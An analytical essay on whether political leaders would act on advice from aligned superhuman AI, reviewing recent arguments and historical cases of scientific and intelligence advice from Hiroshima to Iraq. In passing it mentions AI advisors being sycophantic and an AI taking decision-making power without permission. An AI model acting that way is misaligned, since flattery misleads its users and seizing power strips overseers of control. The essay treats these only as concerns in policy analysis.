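# Whether political leaders would follow the advice of aligned AI systems

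## The question and what it would take to follow advice

Political leaders receive advice from scientists, economists, generals and intelligence services, and they reject much of it. An AI system with better judgement than any of those experts would be a new kind of advisor. Whether leaders would act on its advice matters because one common argument about how to prepare for advanced AI depends on the assumption that they would.

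An aligned AI is one that reliably pursues the aims people intend for it, and alignment is the work of getting it to do so. Each use of the term should specify whose aims are meant, because a system aligned with a president and a system aligned with the citizens could give different advice on the same bill. A superhuman advisor is an AI whose judgement on policy questions is better than that of the best human experts. Superintelligence is a broader term, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) defined in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills.

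### The argument for leaving other problems to aligned AI

Among people who expect superintelligence, many hold that the future turns on alignment alone. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, describe this view in order to dispute it, and cite the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Beth Barnes for it. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Superintelligence will arrive before governments have to settle most of the other hard problems, or those problems can wait for it.
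2. If it is misaligned, it will take control, and any other preparation will have been wasted.
3. If it is aligned, it can find good answers to the remaining problems, better ones than people could find now.
4. The people who hold power will ask for those answers and act on them.

It follows that people should work on alignment now and leave the rest until later.

Bostrom's paper provides much of the support for the idea that an aligned system could find the answers. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would outperform humans at working out which policies lead to which results, and he found it hard to think of any problem that it could not at least help to solve. The premise about leaders has no such defence and is usually left implicit in the word "we". In MacAskill and Moorhouse's wording of the argument, if superintelligence is aligned, "then we can use it to solve the other problems".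 For a pandemic treaty or a limit on autonomous weapons, "we" means a few heads of government, their ministers and the people who have to carry out their orders.

A defender of the argument could answer that a superintelligence need not advise anybody, because a government could let it make the decisions. Bostrom thought a general superintelligence could make its own plans, and he wrote of delegating decisions to it as well as investigations. But a leader would have to agree to this, and one who would not take an AI's advice on a tax or a treaty seems unlikely to let it decide such matters. If the system took that power without permission, most people would call it misaligned.

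### What MacAskill and Moorhouse say about leaders

MacAskill and Moorhouse devote the fifth section of their paper to the argument and accept it for some problems. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery, spending more today on searching for drugs by hand achieves little, because the extra effort helps only until the faster methods arrive. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to arrive late. Bostrom had made a similar distinction in his book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 29*, a reading guide to its final chapter, many questions in mathematics and philosophy can wait for better-equipped people or machines, but questions about AI safety cannot.

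Most of MacAskill and Moorhouse's objections concern timing. A group could seize a country with AI of intermediate ability, and it would control any later superintelligence that might restore the balance of power. Treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate. Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of getting everything, but whichever already had superintelligence would no longer have a reason to share. *Alignment is not all you need* argues that AI may not be good enough to solve these problems until it is highly capable, and that highly capable AI is what causes them.

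None of those objections concerns the premise about leaders. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss it later, in a short passage about when superintelligent help would become usable. Procurement rules or worries about data privacy might keep political decision-makers from using advanced AI at key moments. Even with access, they may be slow to use it because they are unfamiliar with the technology or don't trust it. They might expect to dislike the advice even if it is correct, and they might follow only advice they find intuitively appealing. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to the present, when officials could get better advice by listening to impartial experts but to a significant degree select advisors for personal acquaintance, loyalty and ideological conformity.

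That comparison is the most useful part because it requires no guess about future machines. However, MacAskill and Moorhouse assert it without data, and they treat the whole difficulty as a delay, arguing that trust takes time to build and so work on it should start early. This fits unfamiliarity reasonably well, since that wears off, but it fits a preference for loyal advisors much less well, because a ruler who surrounds himself with loyalists isn't waiting for evidence that impartial experts are good.

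The paper also raises a possibility that is worse for the argument. Once people know that AI can argue for almost any view more skilfully than they can, they may become warier of all arguments, including sound ones. Leaders might then believe a more capable advisor less.

### Goldhaber's hopeful case

In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Ben Goldhaber thinks that listening to AI advisors could avert the catastrophe of an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems and progress accelerates sharply. He sets three conditions. People must have AI advisors that they trust and consult. The advisors must deserve that trust, which for Goldhaber means consistently using reliable methods to find out what is true and avoiding self-deception. They must also share enough of a foundation that different advisors, and the people who use them, can trust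 one another's reasoning. If these conditions hold and an intelligence explosion really is dangerous, advisors everywhere would advise against one, and humanity could coordinate on that advice.

The advisors' shared foundation matters because a government with an excellent private warning still does not know what its rivals believe. If the rivals' advisors reason by the same standards, each government can work out what advice the others are getting, and knows that the others can do the same.

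Goldhaber describes two ways this could happen. In one, everybody has a trustworthy advisor. People learn that they stand to lose from a race to superintelligence and that nearly everyone else has reached the same conclusion, and they form a supermajority that halts the race. In the other, every government listens to AI advisors, which explain the strategic situation to each side, reduce the risk that a government blunders into a conflict, and recommend hardware and institutions that rivals can use to verify each other's restraint. He compares this with the Cold War, when a stable outcome required each side to understand the strategic situation it was in.

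Whether shared advice is enough to stop a race depends on the governments' incentives. It could be enough if each government would hold back when sure that the others would too, and only misunderstanding keeps them racing. But if each government does better by racing whatever the others do, an honest advisor would have to tell it so, and common knowledge of this fact would not help. Verification could change the payoffs, as Goldhaber's second scenario requires, but governments would have to agree to build and accept it, which also depends on their following advice. The first scenario has a different gap, since leaders might not stop the race even if the public wants them to.

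Goldhaber himself lists six doubts about AI advisors. They might be sycophantic, telling users what they would like to hear and so entrenching what each person already believes. People might be unable to check whether the advice is wise. The advice could reflect developers' biases, and he notes that AI companies have a strong incentive to play down catastrophic risk. Many groups will claim to have built a truthful AI, and it may be too hard to tell which of them have. Relying on advisors could gradually disempower human decision-makers. Building trustworthy advisors may also take longer than building merely smarter ones. These doubts are serious, and most of them concern whether the advice would be good or whether people could know that it was. He does not include the possibility that a leader believes the advice but rejects it because he would lose something by following it.

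Carl Shulman, a researcher known for detailed scenarios of superhuman AI, made a related case in *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI (Part 2)*, an interview published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (Wiblin and Harris, 2024). 80,000 Hours introduced the interview as covering, among other themes, the many ways credible AI advisors could have enabled the world to avoid COVID-19. To avoid it, governments would have had to spend money and accept disruption before most voters had seen any harm.

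### Four steps from advice to action

A leader follows advice when it changes both a decision and how that decision is carried out. Receiving a report or citing one in a speech is not enough, and neither is doing what an advisor recommended if the leader had already decided to do it. To follow advice in this sense, a leader must ask for or receive it, believe it, want what it recommends, and be able to carry it out.

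The obstacles in the hopeful and sceptical accounts are spread unevenly across these steps. Procurement rules keep leaders from receiving advice. Unfamiliarity, distrust and nearly all of Goldhaber's doubts concern whether leaders would believe it. Advice that a leader expects to dislike fails mainly because the leader doesn't want to follow it. As for carrying out advice, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the speed of human thought and institutional schedules to hold back good decisions even where superintelligent advisors help. They give the example of a key US meeting on emergency authorisation of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, held almost a month after the company announced its trial results. They suggest that one possible reason was a rule requiring the regulator to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

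Suppose a leader has a 0.8 chance of getting through each of the four steps, given that he has got through the ones before it. The chance that the advice takes effect is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.41. If a superhuman advisor is so convincing that the leader is certain to believe it, the chance rises by ten percentage points, to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.51. The gain is smaller if another step is less likely. If the leader has only a 0.3 chance of wanting what the advice recommends, and the other three steps are at 0.8, certain belief raises the total from 0.15 to 0.19.

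These figures are illustrative and not based on data. The steps are also not independent, so an advisor that improved one would probably change the others, for better or worse. A long record of correct forecasts might make a leader more willing to believe the advice. It might also make the advice embarrassing to ignore, which would give him a reason to want to follow it. An advisor might also find a plan that the leader likes better or that his ministries can manage. But people often judge evidence by whether they welcome its conclusion, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. A leader who does this will not believe advice he does not want to follow, and he may also stop consulting the advisor.

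The sum counts how often advice takes effect but leaves out how much good it does. If a superhuman advisor's recommendations were worth ten times as much as a human expert's, governments that followed 41 per cent of them would still gain enormously. But a large average gain is not enough to support the argument for leaving everything else until later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions to come in rapid succession. If leaders followed good advice on each of ten such decisions with an independent probability of 0.95, the chance that they would follow it on all ten would be only 0.60.

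### Whose aims the advisor serves

"Good advice" is ambiguous, because what is good for a leader may be bad for the people he governs. Chan's *Alignment is not enough* distinguishes a "value-free" sense of alignment, in which an AI does what its users want, from strong alignment, in which it does what humans collectively value. An advisor aligned with a president in the first sense might tell him, correctly, that postponing an unpopular flood defence would help him win the next election. He would have good reason to follow that advice, but the public would be worse off. An advisor aligned with the public would recommend building the defence, against the president's wishes. Bostrom had already warned of a superintelligence that served only its creators or those who commissioned it. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a design choice between an advisor that readily helps a politician advance his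 narrow self-interest and one that refuses and advises only on ends that benefit society. This choice affects whether leaders listen, because the more firmly an advisor puts the public first, the more often it will recommend things that a self-interested leader does not want, and he may be free to choose a different advisor.

### What evidence there is

Governments have never had a superhuman advisor, so all the evidence on how they would treat one is indirect. In some historical cases, leaders had some of the best experts alive and the stakes were very high, but it is seldom clear what those leaders would have done without the advice. Interviews with officials, records of what they cite and experiments on how they read evidence give a more direct view of the separate steps involved in following advice, but mostly for smaller decisions. In formal models, researchers work out when a self-interested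 leader would listen, but the results depend on their assumptions about what the leader wants. Governments' experience with algorithms and statistical forecasts shows how officials respond to a machine that may be more accurate than they are, usually on one narrow task. Other evidence comes from opinion surveys, early reports of politicians consulting chatbots, and institutions such as independent central banks that give experts power of their own.

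What this evidence implies about a superhuman advisor depends on why leaders ignored advice. If a leader could not tell which expert was right, a better advisor might remove that obstacle. But for a leader who understood the advice and stood to lose by following it, an advisor with better judgement would help only if it could find a course he preferred.

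## Scientists' advice on nuclear weapons, 1945 to 1963

The physicists who built the atomic bomb came about as close as any government's advisors have to understanding something nobody else did. Between 1945 and 1963 they advised three American presidents on whether to use nuclear weapons, whether to build far larger ones and whether to stop testing them. The scientists disagreed with one another and several of them changed their minds, so the documents only partly support the usual account that scientists warned and politicians ignored them.

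### The bomb and Japan

In May 1945 the US Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, set up the Interim Committee to advise on atomic policy. Its official task began with "temporary war controls and later publicity" rather than the question of whether to use the bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014). On 1 June the committee nevertheless concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the same museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). Arthur Compton, one of four physicists on the committee's Scientific Panel, briefed the staff of his Chicago laboratory the next day. A group of scientists there, chaired by the physicist James Franck, wrote a reply in just over a week.

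*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) predicted that neither secrecy nor control of uranium supplies would protect the United States for more than a few years. It estimated that once the weapon became known, other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight or ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Navy had expected a Soviet bomb in 1965, the Army in 1960 and the Air Force by 1952. The scientists knew more about this question than the officials they were advising, although people remember warnings that came true better than those that didn't.

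The Franck group's recommendation depended on whether international control of nuclear weapons was possible. If it was, a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that an agreement needed, so the United States should first demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. It could still use the bomb on Japan afterwards, if the United Nations and the American public approved. If control was not possible, the group thought even a demonstration might be a mistake, because an arms race would start as soon as the world saw the weapon, and the United States would do better to delay that while it built up a stockpile.

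Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. Four days later the Scientific Panel gave its own opinion. Its members were Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) reported that scientists' views ranged from a purely technical demonstration to direct military use. The panel leaned towards military use because it could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. It also said it had no special competence in political, social or military problems. The Interim Committee agreed with the panel on 21 June, according to a history published by the US Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information.

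The officials who rejected Franck's advice were following other scientists, who were at least as eminent. The two groups were also largely answering different questions. Franck's group cared most about the world after the war. It never claimed that a demonstration would make Japan surrender, and it doubted that the first bombs would either. The Panel gave more weight to American lives in the current war, and reported that supporters of military use were more concerned with preventing war than with eliminating one weapon. A better advisor could have estimated more accurately how Japan would react or how soon the Soviet Union would catch up, but it could not have determined from the evidence alone how many soldiers' lives Stimson should risk for a better chance of a treaty.

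The government did not take all of the Panel's advice either. The Panel's first recommendation was that, before using the bomb, the United States should tell Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about it and invite suggestions on how to cooperate. According to OSTI, the Interim Committee decided only that President Harry Truman should mention to the Soviet Union, at the coming Potsdam conference, that a new kind of weapon was on its way. On 24 July, Truman told Stalin in a single remark that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. This is an example of selective use, in which a leader takes the advice that supports what he already means to do and drops the rest.

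Leo Szilard, a physicist in Franck's group, tried to reach Truman directly. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities first. Seventy people signed, including Szilard. In a covering letter for an earlier draft, *Petition Request from Szilard to Edward Teller* (1945), Szilard explained that he had based the petition on "purely moral considerations" because arguments from expediency pointed both ways and needed a longer analysis. The petition would have given a president who didn't already share his moral view little reason to change his mind.

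Neither Truman nor Stimson saw Szilard's petition. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, it went from Szilard to Compton, then to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, and then to General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project and disliked Szilard. Groves held it until August, and Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret. The petition's archive file also contains two later lists that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and give the dates when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the documents, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate against the signers.

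On 26 July, while the petition was still on its way, the Allies published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration, and Japan did not accept them. The terms did not mention the emperor's future or the atomic bomb, but they partly met Szilard's request. The petition played no part in the Allies' decision, so this doesn't count as following his advice.

The petition failed at the first of the four steps because Truman never received it. Franck's report got further, but failed because the committee believed the Panel instead and put ending the war first. Reaching Truman might not have helped much. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had argued in person to Roosevelt and Churchill for an early approach to the Soviet Union, and Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime research, had made a similar case to Stimson. Their advice failed too, and Roosevelt kept the project secret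 from Stalin (Galison and Bernstein 1989, *In Any Light*).

### The hydrogen bomb

Physicists had discussed a hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super, since 1942. An atomic bomb would ignite deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen, and a designer could make the explosion bigger by adding more deuterium. The Super became an urgent political question only after the Soviet atomic test of August 1949. In October, Lewis Strauss proposed that the United States respond by building it. Strauss was one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body in charge of the American nuclear programme. The Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists and engineers chaired by Oppenheimer, for advice.

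The General Advisory Committee (1949) wanted atomic weapons for battlefield use and more study of how to expand the production of fissile material. It estimated that a determined effort to build the Super, or hydrogen bomb, had a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years, and warned that only building and exploding one could settle whether it worked. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort, but they disagreed about what the United States should promise about developing the weapon.

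Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, signed a majority annex recommending that the United States commit itself never to build a Super. They thought it might become a weapon of genocide. They also argued that if the Soviet Union built and used one, retaliating with American atomic bombs would be about as effective as retaliating with a Super. Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a minority annex in stronger moral terms, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they recommended a more cautious policy. They wanted the president to invite other nations to join a pledge not to build the weapon, and they expected that existing instruments could detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

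The Commission could not agree. On 7 November it met some of the committee's members again. According to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history, Commissioner Gordon Dean came to feel that the meeting was meant to persuade him rather than to explore the issues, and he grew more annoyed as it went on. Two days later the chairman, David Lilienthal, took a memorandum setting out the commissioners' differing views to the White House. Lilienthal (1949), in *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, told Truman that he and two other commissioners recommended against building the Super at that time. One of the three, the physicist Henry Smyth, added that a decision not to build would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Dean and Strauss wanted to approach Moscow in secret about controlling weapons of mass destruction and, if that failed, to build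 the bomb with the military's agreement.

Other advisors pressed for the bomb without such conditions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) advised that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the bomb. Lawrence campaigned for it. Edward Teller, the physicist who had worked on the idea longest, met Senator Brien McMahon, the chairman of Congress's atomic energy committee. McMahon, who saw no moral difference between one huge explosion and many smaller ones that did the same damage, sent Truman a 5,000-word letter. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) used the opponents' past advice against them. He quoted a June 1945 report in which the Scientific Panel, whose members included Oppenheimer and Fermi, had called thermonuclear reactions one of the most important subjects for research.

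Galison and Bernstein found that most of the leading scientists reversed their positions on the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer and Fermi supported work on it during the war, opposed it on moral grounds in late 1945, supported it again from 1947 and opposed it again in 1949. A president who wanted to follow the scientists would have received different advice depending on the year he asked.

The two camps hardly differed on whether the hydrogen bomb could be built. The advisory committee, the Commission, Strauss and Teller all put the chance at better than even, and their estimates of the time needed ranged from Strauss's two years or so to the committee's five. The main factual dispute was over how the Soviet Union would respond to American restraint. The committee's majority hoped that restraint would set an example and lower the general level of fear. Strauss did not think Moscow would believe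 an announcement of restraint, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that it would not stop other countries from developing the weapon. Nobody in Washington could check either claim. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that nothing would have dissuaded Stalin, and that the Soviet leadership would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. If he was right, an advisor who knew how Stalin thought would have weakened the majority's case.

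Truman referred the question to a special committee made up of Lilienthal and the Secretaries of State and Defense. By one account, when the three met him at the end of January, he asked only whether the Soviets could build the bomb, and they said yes. He complained of "being blitzed" by the military, according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*, but seems to have had little doubt about what he would decide. On 31 January 1950, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman, 1950) announced that he had told the Commission to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In a letter of the same day, preserved in the *Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*, he gave Lilienthal the narrower task of finding out whether the weapon was technically feasible. But in early March he secretly ordered an all-out effort,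 according to The New York Review of Books.

This advice did reach the president. Lilienthal delivered it by hand, with the advisory committee's report attached, and Truman had almost three months to consider it. It failed mainly at the third step, because Truman did not want a policy that might leave the Soviet Union as the only country with the weapon. Carrying it out would also have been hard. Lilienthal and his colleagues had warned Truman that a refusal was unlikely to stay secret and that McMahon's committee was preparing to act, so he would have had to defend it publicly against Congress and his own generals.

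### Where the scientists were wrong, and what happened to Oppenheimer

The advisory committee's estimate of the time needed was fairly accurate. The United States exploded its first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952, three years after the report. Yet Truman had ordered the effort before anyone had a workable design. Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) reported that, as late as August 1950, it was still impossible to tell whether any thermonuclear weapon was feasible or economically sensible. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam resolved the question in 1951 by finding a different method, which uses radiation from an atomic bomb to compress the fusion fuel before it ignites.

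That design made some of the committee's other judgements out of date. The General Advisory Committee had seen no chance that smaller superbombs would be an economical alternative to ordinary atomic bombs, but both superpowers went on to build thermonuclear warheads in many sizes. The majority had also thought it far from certain that the Soviet Union would have a hydrogen bomb within ten years. The Soviets tested a partly thermonuclear weapon in 1953 and one of the modern type in 1955. Others besides the bomb's opponents also made mistakes. The Commission had told Truman that about ten Supers might pollute the atmosphere dangerously, but by the time Strauss wrote to him two weeks later, new studies had raised the number to many hundreds.

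At his security hearing in 1954, Oppenheimer recalled that the 1951 design for the hydrogen bomb had been too technically attractive to argue against. The committee had condemned the weapon in moral terms that would apply to any design, but his testimony suggests that his own objection had depended partly on the old design being a poor one. A leader reading the committee's report could not easily have told how much of the advice rested on technical judgment and how much on moral objections.

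Truman may still have been wrong to overrule the committee. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, written in the 1970s, Herbert York, a physicist who had directed a nuclear weapons laboratory, judged that the committee had been basically correct. His judgment rests on a guess about how the arms race would have gone if the United States had held back, and Sakharov's testimony counts against the more hopeful versions of that guess.

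The Commission, now chaired by Strauss, suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance in December 1953. After a hearing that examined his opposition to the hydrogen bomb and his past communist associations, it voted four to one in June 1954 not to restore the clearance, with Smyth dissenting. The majority based its opinion on Oppenheimer's character and associations, and denied having given weight to his views on the bomb. Galison and Bernstein nonetheless conclude that his opposition later harmed him, and they report that Conant may have lost the presidency of the National Academy of Sciences over the same issue. Oppenheimer's contract as a consultant was due to expire the day after the vote, so the Commission could have simply let it lapse. Ruling against him showed other scientists that they might be punished for unwelcome advice. Rulers who fear able subordinates go further and choose advisors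 for loyalty over competence.

### The test ban

Four years later, scientists who had lost the argument over the hydrogen bomb helped to change President Dwight Eisenhower's policy on nuclear testing. Fallout from an American test in the Pacific in 1954 had sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and public pressure to stop testing grew. Eisenhower was interested in a halt, but he heard about testing mostly from Strauss, who opposed one. In June 1957 Strauss brought Teller and Lawrence to the White House, where they told Eisenhower that further tests would lead to bombs with very little fallout.

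Eisenhower sought advice from a wider range of scientists after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite that October. He appointed James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as his science advisor and brought a committee of scientists into the White House. Its members included Rabi, who had signed the 1949 minority annex, and Hans Bethe, another opponent of the hydrogen bomb. In the spring of 1958 they advised him that a halt to nuclear testing by both sides would on balance favour the United States, and that a monitoring network could detect most violations.

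Eisenhower then proposed to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that experts from both sides study together how to detect nuclear tests. The experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 and agreed on a network of 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships, which would have a good chance of detecting explosions down to about five kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a treaty and to suspend American tests for a year if the Soviet Union did the same. Neither country tested from November 1958 until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961.

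Data from American underground tests in the autumn of 1958 undermined the Geneva experts' advice by showing that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had assumed. Other scientists calculated that a country could cheat by setting off a bomb in a large cavity, which would muffle it. Inspecting the sites of suspicious tremors could have settled many doubtful cases, but the Soviet Union regarded inspection as spying. By early 1963 the United States was asking for seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would allow three. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which President John F. Kennedy's administration signed with the Soviet Union and Britain that August, avoided the dispute by banning only tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which each side could detect without sending anyone onto the other's territory. Underground testing remained legal.

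The scientists' advice was easier to follow in 1958 than in 1949, though the advisors were no wiser and some were the same people. Eisenhower already wanted something close to what they recommended. He hesitated because he feared that the Soviet Union would cheat, and they could address that fear by proposing to detect tests with seismographs. They recommended restraint by both countries at once, whereas the majority in 1949 had wanted the United States to give up the Super whatever the Soviet Union did. Fermi and Rabi's 1949 proposal of a shared pledge, policed by detecting tests, was much closer to the later treaty, but Truman decided without putting it to Moscow. Soviet scientists also agreed with the Geneva finding that detection could work, so Eisenhower did not have to rely on his own experts alone. Stopping tests in the open air pleased voters who were worried about fallout, while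 the weapons laboratories could continue their work underground.

A superhuman advisor might have achieved more in this case than in the earlier ones. If it had found a reliable way to tell a small explosion from an earthquake at long range, the dispute over inspections would have mattered much less, and a ban on all testing might have been possible. Kennedy would still have needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve it, and many senators accepted the partial ban on the understanding that underground tests would continue.

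## Warnings about war, disease and climate

Governments employ many people to warn them. Intelligence analysts estimate what other countries can and will do, and health officials run exercises to see whether hospitals could cope with an epidemic. In the months before the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Bush administration used one very bad estimate from its intelligence agencies but did not use several good ones from the same agencies.

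### Iraq's weapons

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and could have a bomb by the end of the decade, that it had biological weapons, and that it probably held up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. After the invasion, American investigators found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, no stocks of biological weapons and no substantial stocks of chemical weapons.

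President George W. Bush appointed the WMD Commission to find out what had gone wrong. Its *Case Study* of Iraq blamed thin evidence and poor reasoning. Analysts had learned after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq's nuclear programme was much further along than they had thought, and some came to treat evidence against weapons programmes as a sign of successful concealment. When Iraq tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, most agencies concluded that it wanted them to enrich uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, but analysts dismissed the rocket explanation as a cover story. Almost all their information on mobile biological weapons plants came from one informant, a fabricator code-named Curveball. Serious doubts about him emerged after the agencies finished the estimate, but nobody passed them to Secretary of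 State Colin Powell, who was trying to remove questionable claims from a speech to the United Nations.

Policymakers may share the blame for the estimates of Iraq's weapons. In *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011), an essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, the political scientist Joshua Rovner argues that the estimates became more alarming from the summer of 2002 because of politicization, which is pressure to make advice fit a policy already chosen. No earlier estimate had put Iraq's chemical stockpile above 100 tons. Analysts based the new upper limit of 500 tons on what Iraq had owned before the Gulf War, not on new information. Officials asked about the same issues so often that some analysts suspected the officials of wanting a particular answer. The CIA removed phrases such as "we judge" from the public version of the estimate and played down the agencies' disagreements.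 One of Tony Blair's communications staff suggested issuing the British government's dossier in the name of the Joint Intelligence Committee, because the media would find it more interesting.

The WMD Commission found no evidence of political pressure, and the analysts it interviewed all denied that pressure had changed their judgements. This did not surprise Paul Pillar, the senior intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia at the time. In a Council on Foreign Relations interview, *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq*, he said that investigators had in effect asked analysts whether anyone had twisted their arms, and that politicization is almost never that blatant. Policymakers' questions determine what analysts spend their time on. The commission itself had noticed that drafts that suit current policy get through internal review more easily, and Pillar explained that managers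 wanted to avoid giving policymakers unwelcome assessments. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that managers had forced an analyst out of the CIA's weapons centre after he pressed for a reassessment of its claims about chemical weapons, which the commission had attributed to bad management. SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States* points out that the commission also had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence.

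Even so, analysts' own error probably explains most of what was wrong. Pillar, though critical of the administration, suspected that without politicization the agencies would have reached much the same judgements about weapons, with different caveats and emphasis. His view is more credible because it reflects badly on his own profession. Pressure probably had more effect on how certain the estimates sounded and on whether anyone revisited them. In the last month before the war, Saddam Hussein cooperated with UN inspectors, who still found no weapons programmes, yet neither the American nor the British agencies reconsidered. Rovner argues that this was because they had published their conclusions and would have had to admit a mistake in public. The political scientist Robert Jervis gives another explanation in *The mother of all post-mortems* (2017). He writes that by the end of 2002 American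 intelligence officers realised their country was going to war whatever they said, and they essentially stopped doing serious and unbiased work.

A superhuman AI advisor would have made better sense of the aluminium tubes and might have caught Curveball, but it still could not have been sure that Iraq had disarmed. Only a handful of Saddam's closest advisors knew about some of his decisions to stop weapons programs, and the commission thought that doubts would have remained even if American spies had reached one of them. An honest AI would have given a probability and warned how little evidence supported it. Presidents often want more certainty than that. Jervis argues in The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence* that they need intelligence to help sell their policies, and need to see one policy as clearly better than the others to sleep at night.

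A better estimate also probably would not have prevented the war. Bush and Blair both believed that Saddam would never change, and Jervis finds no evidence that either thought Iraq could be disarmed while Saddam remained in power. An advisor who told them that Saddam probably had no weapons that year would not have changed that belief.

### Iraq after Saddam

In January 2003 the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the American intelligence agencies, produced two papers on what would follow an invasion of Iraq. The State Department's director of policy planning had asked for one of them. *Principal Challenges in Post-Saddam Iraq* (2003), prepared under Pillar, predicted that building an Iraqi democracy would be long, difficult and probably turbulent. The analysts saw a significant chance that Iraqi groups would fight each other unless an occupying force prevented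 it. Sunni Arabs stood to lose their privileged position, Shia would want power to match their numbers, and people would take revenge on those who had served the old regime. The analysts also warned that most Iraqis would not accept an indefinite foreign occupation, even if they welcomed the troops at first.

Most of this came true. The papers went to officials throughout the national security bureaucracy, including Bush's deputy national security advisor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush was told twice of Iraq challenges*, an account of a Senate committee's investigation. Jay Rockefeller, the Democrat who chaired the committee, said the administration had clearly not planned for any of the dangers. Bush replied that "we were warned about a lot of things," and that only some of them had happened. Christopher Bond, the committee's senior Republican, complained that its report picked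 out the warnings that seemed important in retrospect. Bush and Bond had a point, since the analysts had also wrongly predicted that the war's boost to terrorism worldwide would fade within three to five years. But Dianne Feinstein, a Democratic member, considered the assessments of generally high quality, The Nation reported.

Any official could have found out how hard the occupation of Iraq would be, so ignorance cannot explain the failure to prepare. Pillar said that almost none of the work on post-war Iraq relied on secret information, because the analysts drew on history, culture and outside experts.

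According to Pillar, the agencies never judged that Saddam had anything close to an alliance with al-Qaeda, but administration officials used scraps of raw intelligence to suggest one. Pillar also recalled, in an article quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (2012), that the agencies had concluded Saddam was unlikely to attack the United States with unconventional weapons, or give them to terrorists, unless the United States invaded. So the administration publicised the agencies' mistaken judgements about weapons, which favoured war, and neglected their largely correct judgements about terrorism and the occupation, which didn't. Jervis found that Britain's intelligence services also judged correctly that Saddam's ties to terrorists were minimal and that Iraq would be hard to govern, and that this had no effect on British decision-makers either.

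Three judgements cannot establish a general rule, and leaders had their own reasons to suspect Saddam, who had used chemical weapons before. But they took up the parts of the advice that helped a case they were already making, regardless of how good those parts were.

The occupation papers are harder to explain in this way, because they did not recommend against invading, and a president who had decided on war still had every reason to want the occupation to go well. Perhaps serious planning would have required estimates of troops and money that would have helped the war's opponents. If so, an advisor that served Bush's aims and privately offered him a workable occupation plan might have got further than one that simply listed dangers. That would have been better for Iraqis than no plan, but it would have done nothing for anyone who thought the invasion itself was the mistake.

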